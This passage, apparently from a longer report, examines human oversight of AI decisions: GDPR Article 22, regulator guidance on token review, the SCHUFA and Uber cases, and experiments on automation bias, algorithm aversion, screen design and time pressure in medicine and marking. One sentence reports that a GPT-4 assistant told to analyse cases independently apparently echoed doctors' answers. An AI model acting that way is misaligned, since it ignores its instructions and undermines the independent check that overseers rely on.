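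### When a human's part is too slight to count

The Spanish example concerns the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. This right belongs to the pupil, patient or borrower, not to the professional, whose involvement matters only for determining whether the decision was "solely" automated.

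Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article is worded as a right but works as a general prohibition. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. So someone reviews the case either before the decision takes effect, in which case the prohibition does not apply, or on request after the system has decided alone under an exception.

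Token human review does not satisfy the first option. According to the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which AEPD quotes, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The decision remains automated if she routinely applies the system's result without actually influencing it, but not if she treats the result as a recommendation and takes other factors into account.

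AEPD breaks this down into things that an organisation can check:

- whether the person has the power to change the outcome;
- whether she has the training to judge it, such as the relevant medical specialty for a diagnosis;
- whether she is independent and diligent;
- whether she has the means, which include information, tools, a chance to step in before the decision takes effect, and time.

The authority calculates that someone who must review 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour day has to read about 21 pages a minute. That is too fast for a real review, even if the reviewer has a formal right to override the system. The teacher with 90 seconds for a six-page handwritten essay has to read only four pages a minute, but a school would still struggle to show that she had considered all the relevant data about the pupil.

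The point about independence helps the teacher most. The AEPD treats it as a warning sign if an organisation limits how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or if reviewers suffer a disadvantage for disputing them. It adds that the money already spent on a system can discourage people from questioning it. When the head punishes the teacher for changing 30 marks, he therefore creates evidence against the school. A pupil who fails could argue that no teacher was free to decide otherwise, so the machine's mark was in substance the decision. The teacher cannot bring that claim herself, but she can remind the head that a pupil could bring it.

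The AEPD's list is guidance, and a court could weigh the factors differently. But it is the most concrete account of what would count in law as a real override. Its factors largely match the AI Act's requirements, with freedom from pressure added.

### The score that was itself the decision

The Court of Justice took the idea further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses personal data to score how likely people are to repay their debts. It sends the score to banks and other businesses, which decide whether to offer a contract. The bank's staff therefore appeared to make the whole decision.

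The Court rejected this division. According to the AEPD's summary of the judgment, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the score plays a decisive role in the recipient's own decision.

Without the SCHUFA ruling, two organisations could have split the process so that neither was responsible for an automated decision. The bank could have said that its employee made the decision, and the agency could have said that it only supplied a number. After SCHUFA, the agency needs one of the exceptions for the scoring, and the person scored can invoke the safeguards against the company that knows how the score was calculated.

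The same reasoning might apply to an outside company that marks exams for schools. If the schools adopt nearly all of its marks without reviewing them, the marking itself could count as the decision. But SCHUFA was responsible in its own right for the data it processed, while a marking company might act only on a school's instructions. In that case, the school alone would probably have to answer for the automated decision.

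If an organisation loses this argument and no exception applies, its decision was unlawful, and it can face a fine from a data protection authority as well as a new review. The largest recent example is the fine on the ride-hailing company Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has ended the practice and appealed against the fine.

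The Dutch authority treated these decisions as fully automated, so the case offers little guidance on how much human involvement is enough. That would be harder to judge for a company that employs reviewers but gives them 20 seconds per driver. The case does show the consequences a company could face if a regulator concludes that its reviewers made no difference.

The 2026 AI reform, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. The amended AI Act also states that, apart from a few special provisions on data, it does not affect the GDPR. Any change to Article 22 of the GDPR would have to come from the separate reform of data protection law.

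### An incentive to add a token human

An organisation that puts a person between the system and the decision can say that the prohibition in Article 22 no longer applies. Levitina points out that it may then decide not to tell people about the automation, because the duty to explain the system's logic is tied to decisions under Article 22. A pupil who does not know that a machine proposed the mark has no reason to ask how closely the teacher checked it, which makes token oversight harder to detect.

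Her main criticism is that the GDPR makes organisations accountable for having a human reviewer but sets no standards for the reviewer's work. The AI Act adds requirements for competence, training and authority, which she considers an improvement but not enough. She proposes that organisations set qualifications and performance standards for reviewers. She also proposes that the data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis the GDPR already requires for such systems, examine the reviewers as well as the software.

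This would give regulators something to inspect, but it could also harm the reviewers it is meant to strengthen. An impatient manager would welcome a performance standard for reviewers. If the standard measures cases per hour or agreement with the system, it formalizes the pressure that AEPD warns about. It helps only if it measures whether the final decisions were right, which takes longer and costs more to find out.

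Levitina also suggests that data protection officers, the internal experts who monitor whether an organisation complies with the GDPR, could advise on how reviewers work and check the results. The GDPR forbids employers to dismiss or penalise these officers for doing their job. EU law thus protects data protection officers and reviewers on delivery platforms, but not the teachers or doctors who oversee high-risk systems.

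### Blame for following and blame for overriding

Freedom to override is worth less if the professional expects to be penalised for using it. The fines in the AI Act and the GDPR mostly fall on organisations, but individual professionals can still face a negligence claim, a disciplinary hearing or a complaint to a medical board, under rules that differ from country to country.

Suppose a doctor misses a fracture on an X-ray and sends the patient home with a broken wrist. If the AI system missed it too and she agreed with it, she can at least say that a certified system also detected no fracture. If the system correctly reported the fracture and she overruled it, the file contains both the warning and her rejection of it, which a lawyer could use as strong evidence against her.

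The excuse that "the computer agreed with me" has limits, because the hospital assigned her to the system to catch its errors. A court could reasonably blame her in both cases, but her behaviour depends on which one she fears more.

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability, in her own judgement, that the system is wrong about this image. Let *F* be the personal cost she expects if she follows a wrong output, and *O* the cost if she overrides a right one. If she thinks only of herself, she will override when

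*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, or equivalently when *p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*).

If overriding a correct output and following a wrong one are equally bad for the professional, she will override when she thinks the output is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a wrongful override is three times as bad for her, that threshold rises to 75%, so she will accept an output that she believes has a 60% chance of being wrong. If following a wrong output is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and she will override some outputs that she thinks are probably right.

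Doctors also consider the patient, for whom the two errors are rarely equally bad. Missing a fracture may be much worse than putting a healthy wrist in plaster, which is a good reason to move the threshold. Blame becomes a problem when it moves the threshold for reasons unrelated to the patient. An outsider who saw only the resulting decisions could easily mistake following the system too often for automation bias, and overriding it too often for algorithm aversion. Because the cause is blame, a course on cognitive bias would not correct either pattern.

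Employers influence how risky it is for a professional to override the system or accept its output, sometimes without meaning to. If the log records each override with a name but does not record acceptances, auditors will easily find wrongful overrides but will find wrongly accepted outputs only if someone re-examines undisputed cases. Demanding written reasons only from those who disagree with the system also favours acceptance. A hospital would bring the two risks closer together if it reviewed a random sample of both kinds of decision and treated an unexamined acceptance as seriously as a careless override.

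Managers can also limit overrides openly. In the first section's example, the system got 20 of 200 X-rays wrong. If the hospital let each doctor override it five times before she had to explain herself to the head of department, a doctor who wanted to avoid that conversation could correct at most 5 of the 20 errors, even if she recognised all of them. Doctor A, who corrected 12 errors but also changed 10 correct results, made 22 overrides, more than four times that limit. Such a quota would keep the recorded override rate low, which would make the system look reliable.

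## Noticing that an output is wrong

A doctor who has full authority to override the system, and whose manager never asks her to justify doing so, can still send a patient home with a broken wrist if the system detects no fracture and she sees none either. She has no reason to consider an override. Much of the experimental research on this problem comes from radiology, where researchers can check a decision against a tissue sample or a later scan.

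An overseer can fail in two ways. If a program that screens essays for copying doesn't flag a copied essay, the teacher may miss it too, which psychologists call an error of omission. She makes an error of commission if the program flags an honest essay and she accuses the pupil. She can check a wrong flag against the text. But when the program misses a copied essay, nothing on the screen prompts her to look again, and an override button is little help because there is no finding to reject.

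### Why careful people stop looking

People struggle to keep checking carefully when they rarely find errors. Suppose a system misreads 1 in 100 X-rays and a doctor reviews 20 a day. She will see about one error in a five-day week. Her checking changes nothing on the other four days, and if she misses the error, she may never find out.

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that software which highlights suspicious areas reduces this effect when it is accurate, but that when it is inaccurate, people rely on it too much and miss more cancers.

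People searching for one thing can also miss something obvious. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The experiment did not involve AI, but an AI system that draws a box around one suspicious spot could narrow a radiologist's search in the same way.

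Seeing the output can also shift a person's judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without telling them, the researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the recommendation came first, the readers followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When it came after their own reading, they were misled almost as often, changing a correct rating to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (34%).

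Half of the images in Pesapane's experiment showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a clinical product would be. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in a hospital.

An output can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave mixed reasons for changing a rating after they saw the AI output, including that it had pointed them to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital's log of overrides would not show these changes in confidence, since the rating stayed the same.

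Finally, the overseer often cannot see what the output is based on. A teacher can reread an essay, but a doctor cannot recalculate a risk score that a system derived from hundreds of entries in a patient's record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Some errors can't be detected from a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation scored its ability to tell patients with sepsis from those without at 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital staff who used it had not detected its poor performance. When a patient the system rated low-risk develops sepsis, the doctor sees one wrong prediction,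 which even an excellent system sometimes makes.

Overseers are much better able to notice a wrong output when they have information the system lacks. The reviewer at the delivery platform who sees that a suspended courier was in hospital can recognise the mistake without understanding the software.

### Unflagged cancers and false alarms

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the same people. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system failed to mark and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

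The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had not marked fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But the readers correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, 39% with the AI compared with 21% without it.

One healthy case, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, may help explain the improvement. The system marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers relied on the system in both kinds of case, and in one kind this happened to lead them to the right answer.

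Eye-tracking gave some support to the idea that people look less carefully when the AI marks nothing. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, slightly fewer than the 0.47 they made unaided. All ten read the cases unaided first, and no comparison group read them twice without AI, so the second reading itself may explain part of the change. It seems unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points.

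Less experienced people seem more likely to be misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI. Experience may explain why the readers in the British study resisted false marks, but it did not stop them from missing the cancers.

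### Deliberately wrong ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the experiment that other researchers cite most readily on this subject. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

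| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still gave the wrong rating in over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

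The middle column shows that inexperienced radiologists departed from a correct suggestion, and so gave a wrong rating, about 20% of the time. They also corrected wrong suggestions about 20% of the time, though they may have rejected more of them and chosen another wrong category. Because the two rates are about equal, such an overseer adds errors overall when the system is usually right.

Inexperienced radiologists were also much easier to push towards a more alarming rating than very experienced ones. In a screening programme, that would mean recalling more healthy women for further tests.

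The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided reading, so the drop from 80% to 20% does not measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Some of the 80% presumably reflects help from correct suggestions, and the radiologists would probably have scored somewhere in between on their own. The figure for the most experienced group is also uncertain because the group had only five people. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, the average reading time fell as the experiment went on. Fading attention or practice could explain this.

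### Faulty advice in hospital diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did have a baseline in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a systematically biased one. According to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not.

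With the ordinary model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline without AI. With the biased model, it fell 11.3 points below that baseline, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not prevent the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level they reached without advice.

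The explanations had been image-based, so the clinicians could in principle have seen what the model was responding to. Other experiments on explanations disagree with each other:

- In Pesapane's study, heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI cut both kinds of bias roughly in half. Every reader saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, though, after the most practice.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with AI. Adding explanations brought them to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain.
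- AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on chest images that readers interpreted with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Better written reasons from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions and more likely to accept its wrong ones.

Expertise may explain some of the disagreement. A breast radiologist can judge whether a highlighted patch of tissue is worth worrying about. Jabbour's participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who may have found it harder to recognise that a model was relying on the wrong part of a chest X-ray.

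*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether doctors notice errors in a chatbot's advice, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

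Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the sound recommendations in the other three cases helped both groups equally, the loss on the three faulty ones was about twice as large.

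The doctors could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The trial had no group without AI, so its results can't show whether the doctors with faulty advice would have done better without any.

All of these experiments included far more errors than a working product should produce. In the Dratsch, Pesapane and Pakistani studies, the output was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases. It is hard to know which way the results are distorted. Participants who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious, but they also had little time to learn a new system's weaknesses, and no real patient would suffer if they got a case wrong.

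### When people distrust the system

Other research shows the opposite problem. The largest experiment here, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. Each professional chose twelve times which of two applicants to "hire" or "lend to", and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. One group decided alone. Another group received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. Another received them from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans.

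The professionals saw how the generic AI rated each characteristic, including gender, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as they followed the fair AI.

They did not follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to the companion paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

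The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they disadvantaged both women and Italians. Recommendations that people mostly ignore can have this effect if they are always biased in the same direction, because the few choices they change add up.

Unlike someone who overlooks a tumour, the professionals had the information they needed to recognise the discrimination. They had no strong reason to act on it, so making the bias easier to notice would not have been enough. The researchers paid them for picking good performers, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two, at 92% against 85% in the banking version. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and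 asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

An overseer can also trust a system's output about some people and distrust it about others. In a 2023 article on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits a stereotype. Suppose a teacher believes that boys write carelessly. She accepts the low marks a system proposes for boys, but when it proposes a high mark for a boy, she rereads his work until she finds a reason to lower it. Her override rate could look reasonable, and in each case she could say she had exercised her own judgement.

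Gaudeul and colleagues place that article among several that find people rely on AI selectively when it supports what they already believe. Another article on their list, by Selten and two co-authors, reports in its title that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment". Agreement with one's professional judgement is a good reason to accept an output if that judgement is sound. It is a problem when the judgement is a prejudice, and an observer can find it hard to tell which it is.

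The Joint Research Centre's own experiment offers only partial support. The professionals who took part more often chose the kind of applicant they had said they preferred, with or without AI. The AI's recommendations did little to weaken or strengthen the effect of these preferences.

People can also be more alert to a machine's mistakes than to a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a human. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%).

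### Losing the skill to disagree

To catch an error, the overseer usually needs to be able to do the task herself. She may lose that ability if she practises less because the system does the task for her. The most often cited evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study published in 2025. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they began using AI routinely, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, according to Sánchez.

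That is a relative fall of about a fifth, which would be alarming if the AI had caused it. But the study compared an earlier period with a later one, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Once a clinic has AI, staff may also use it for the patients they worry about and not for the rest, who would have fewer adenomas anyway. A stronger study would have compared these doctors with others who worked without AI throughout the same months, or assigned AI to doctors at random. Sánchez classes the result as a signal, meaning it gives reason to test a hypothesis but does not establish it.

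The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they notice its errors while using it. The two probably depend on much the same skill, but the six-point fall doesn't show how much the error-catching rate fell, if it fell at all.

People still in training may never acquire the skill. If so, experiments with today's senior radiologists, who learned to read images before they had AI, could make oversight look safer than it will be in twenty years. Commenting on the British eye-tracking study, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, according to AuntMinnie.

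### Whether training and warnings help

The experiments offer little evidence that the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for helps much on its own. In the Pakistani trial, faulty advice lowered the doctors' scores despite their 20 hours of training. All 44 doctors had taken the training, so the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

People who insist on making the decision themselves can also be swayed. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs, and one said of an AI answer that "I would never simply adopt it". Three admitted that an AI output had once come close to influencing them strongly. Most had already caught a chatbot inventing information, so they knew without a manual that it can be wrong.

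The Joint Research Centre gave its professionals a warning about the generic AI similar to one a provider might print, but this did not make them more sceptical of that system than of the fair one. The pay scheme gave them a reason to disregard the warning, and an employer's hiring targets might do the same.

Specific warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on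 the average judgement of three other language models.

The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small or nearly twice as large. The score covered sound recommendations as well as faulty ones, so if the warnings made doctors doubt some good advice, the improvement elsewhere more than made up for it. This is evidence against the concern that any warning strong enough to work will also lead people to reject correct outputs. Qazi and colleagues tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed doctors where to look, while the general figure applied equally to all six cases.

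Other measures have less evidence behind them. In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these. Sánchez notes that general training against cognitive bias has brought inconsistent benefit in medicine, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as bias does. Teaching doctors more about fractures might therefore help them catch a system's errors as much as teaching them about automation bias would.

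The traffic light can also fail, because it depends on other models recognising the error, and models that learned from similar data may make the same one. The doctor would then see a wrong diagnosis with a green light beside it, and have even less reason to check it.

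## Rejecting an output: screens, extra steps and time

Suppose the teacher has read the essay that the system marked 9 and is fairly sure it deserves a 13. On a good screen, she types 13 over the 9. On a bad one, she opens a separate menu, enters the new mark, picks a reason from a list, explains it in a text box and waits for the head of department to approve the change. If she lets the 9 stand, she clicks once or does nothing.

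The extra work favours the 9 whatever the essay is worth, and the earlier formula for blame can show by how much. Let *e* be the extra effort of rejecting an output compared with accepting it, which she pays whether or not she turns out to be right. With *O* and *F* still her costs for a wrongful override and a wrongful acceptance, she now overrides only when

*p* > (*O* + *e*) / (*O* + *F*).

If either mistake would take up ten minutes of her time, four extra minutes per rejection raise the threshold from 50% to 70%. Ten extra minutes raise it to 100%, so she never overrides the system. A teacher who cares about the pupil adds the pupil's loss to *F*, which lowers the threshold. Extra steps therefore probably discourage seemingly minor corrections the most.

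Because *e* is a difference, a school can also reduce it by making acceptance slower. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a grading platform for science and engineering courses that lets instructors hide the machine's grade or require a person to confirm it. If confirmation is required, a grade no longer stands just because nobody looked at it, though confirming it is still quicker than correcting it.

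Some reviewers do not know how to make a correction. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, gives the example of a manager whose monitoring software reports an underperforming employee. She sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to change anything in the system.

### Explaining only the rejections

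The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not apply there. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to obtain documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, because officials must explain only rejections. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

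The Home Office says that staff consider every recommendation, may accept or reject it, and have no targets for either, according to a decision by the British information regulator ICO. Even without targets, staff with a backlog may favour acceptance because each rejection takes longer, which is the risk that the campaigners at Privacy International describe.

Neither account includes the share of recommendations that officials reject, and nobody appears to have compared the form with one that asks for reasons whether officials accept or reject a recommendation, so its effect on decisions is unknown. Its effect on the records is clearer. When Privacy International complained to the regulator, lawyers for some of the migrants said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. A migrant who wants to challenge such a decision then has no reasoning to dispute.

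Explanations of rejections show where a tool goes wrong, so the ministry could defend the rule. But users could provide much of that information in a few seconds by choosing from a short list of common reasons.

In an EU example that AP takes from other researchers, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. The staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. Fear of blame was clearly part of the reason, so the case does not show what effect the extra effort alone would have had.

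Defaults can also favour rejection. Doctors can often dismiss a prescribing alert with one click, and after enough pointless alerts they may dismiss new ones without reading them.

### Showing the output before or after

A school could spare a teacher from having to reject the machine's mark by hiding it until she has entered her own. If the two marks differed, the screen would show both. In Pesapane's mammogram experiment, however, having the human judge first barely helped.

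*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, also found little difference between having AI available from the start and answering alone first. The doctors worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who first wrote down their own answers scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant.

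Doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who started with the AI. That difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The AI alone scored slightly higher than both groups, so a doctor could do well by accepting nearly all of its advice. The trial therefore shows little about how either order affects the rejection of wrong advice.

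It did reveal a flaw in the second procedure. The doctors pasted their own answers into the chat together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A marking program should therefore record its mark before it receives the teacher's, or its mark may partly repeat the teacher's.

Order mattered more in *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with shoppers. An AI summary of product reviews moved people's ratings more when they saw it before the reviews than after. The reviews themselves had the same influence in either position. The result fits the idea that people anchor on an output they see early, though rating a product is very different from making a professional judgement.

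Delaying the output can lead people to decide without seeing it, and may also slow them down. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested delayed recommendations for medical emergencies. In 134 of 408 decisions, participants chose an answer and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. A review of studies on lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, estimates that showing the AI's marks after the radiologist's own reading adds about 78 seconds per scan, while showing them from the start saves about 11 seconds. Neither figure was statistically significant, so the true effects could be quite different.

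### Explanations, pauses and compromises

The radiology experiments gave conflicting results on whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research that may explain why. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Other research it cites found that explanations can make people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones.

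Marking shows how this could happen. If a program takes two points off a physics answer with the explanation that the pupil forgot to convert the units in line 3, the teacher can check line 3. If it gives an essay a 9 with the explanation that "the argument lacks depth", she has to read the whole essay to find out whether that is true. If she doesn't read it, the explanation only makes the mark seem more carefully considered.

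Designers can also interrupt reviewers by delaying the output, requiring a judgement before showing it, or asking why the suggestion might be wrong. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

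*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A school that can configure its own software may well switch off the most useful safeguard after users complain.

When the output is a mark or a percentage, a reviewer can also choose a figure between their own and the system's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's figure (a reliance of around 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure).

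If the teacher also splits the difference, her 13 and the machine's 9 become an 11. The log records an override, but half the error remains. If she would have given another pupil an 11 and the machine gives a 7, the compromise is a 9, and the pupil fails. Splitting the difference is reasonable when two independent judgements are about equally reliable, but much less so when she has a specific reason to distrust the machine's mark, such as a page missing from the scan.

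### What time pressure changes

Rosbach and colleagues also set a time limit for half of the images. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it. In about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, experts who had been on the correct side of an important clinical threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger.

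The AI still improved the experts' average accuracy, and hurrying harmed their work less when they used it. A hospital that cannot give its pathologists more time may therefore be right to give them the AI, even though they will check its output less well when rushed.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that participants under time pressure used AI advice less appropriately and were less accurate, which the study attributes to rushing. When participants stood to lose money instead, they spent 40% longer on their first decision but did not use the advice better.

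In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were more likely to keep to their own correct answer when the AI was wrong (a higher error-catching rate), but also more likely to reject the AI when it was right (a higher needless-override rate). The extra time may not have caused either increase, because people also take longer over cases they find hard.

The best order of work may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and different groups could use a chatbot at the start, throughout, near the end or never.

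People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, but people given 30 minutes did better if they began alone, and they also remembered more of the documents. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so they would have been poor judges of which arrangement suited them.

This experiment involved writing rather than checking a machine's answer, but it suggests a limit to the advice that people should decide first. Hiding the machine's mark until the teacher has chosen her own makes sense if she has time to read the essay, but if she has only two minutes, she will enter a rough guess.

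### Four hours for 120 scripts

Marking 120 exam scripts independently takes a teacher 20 hours at ten minutes each. If a school buys an AI system and allots two minutes per script for checking its marks, the teacher has four hours, an hour more than the school in the earlier example allowed.

With two minutes for a script of six handwritten pages, the teacher has 20 seconds a page. That is enough to see whether the scan is complete and whether the pupil answered the right question. She would probably notice if the program had given a 14 to an almost blank script. But she is unlikely to follow an argument across six pages well enough to tell a 9 from a 13, unless the program points her to a passage that settles which mark is right.

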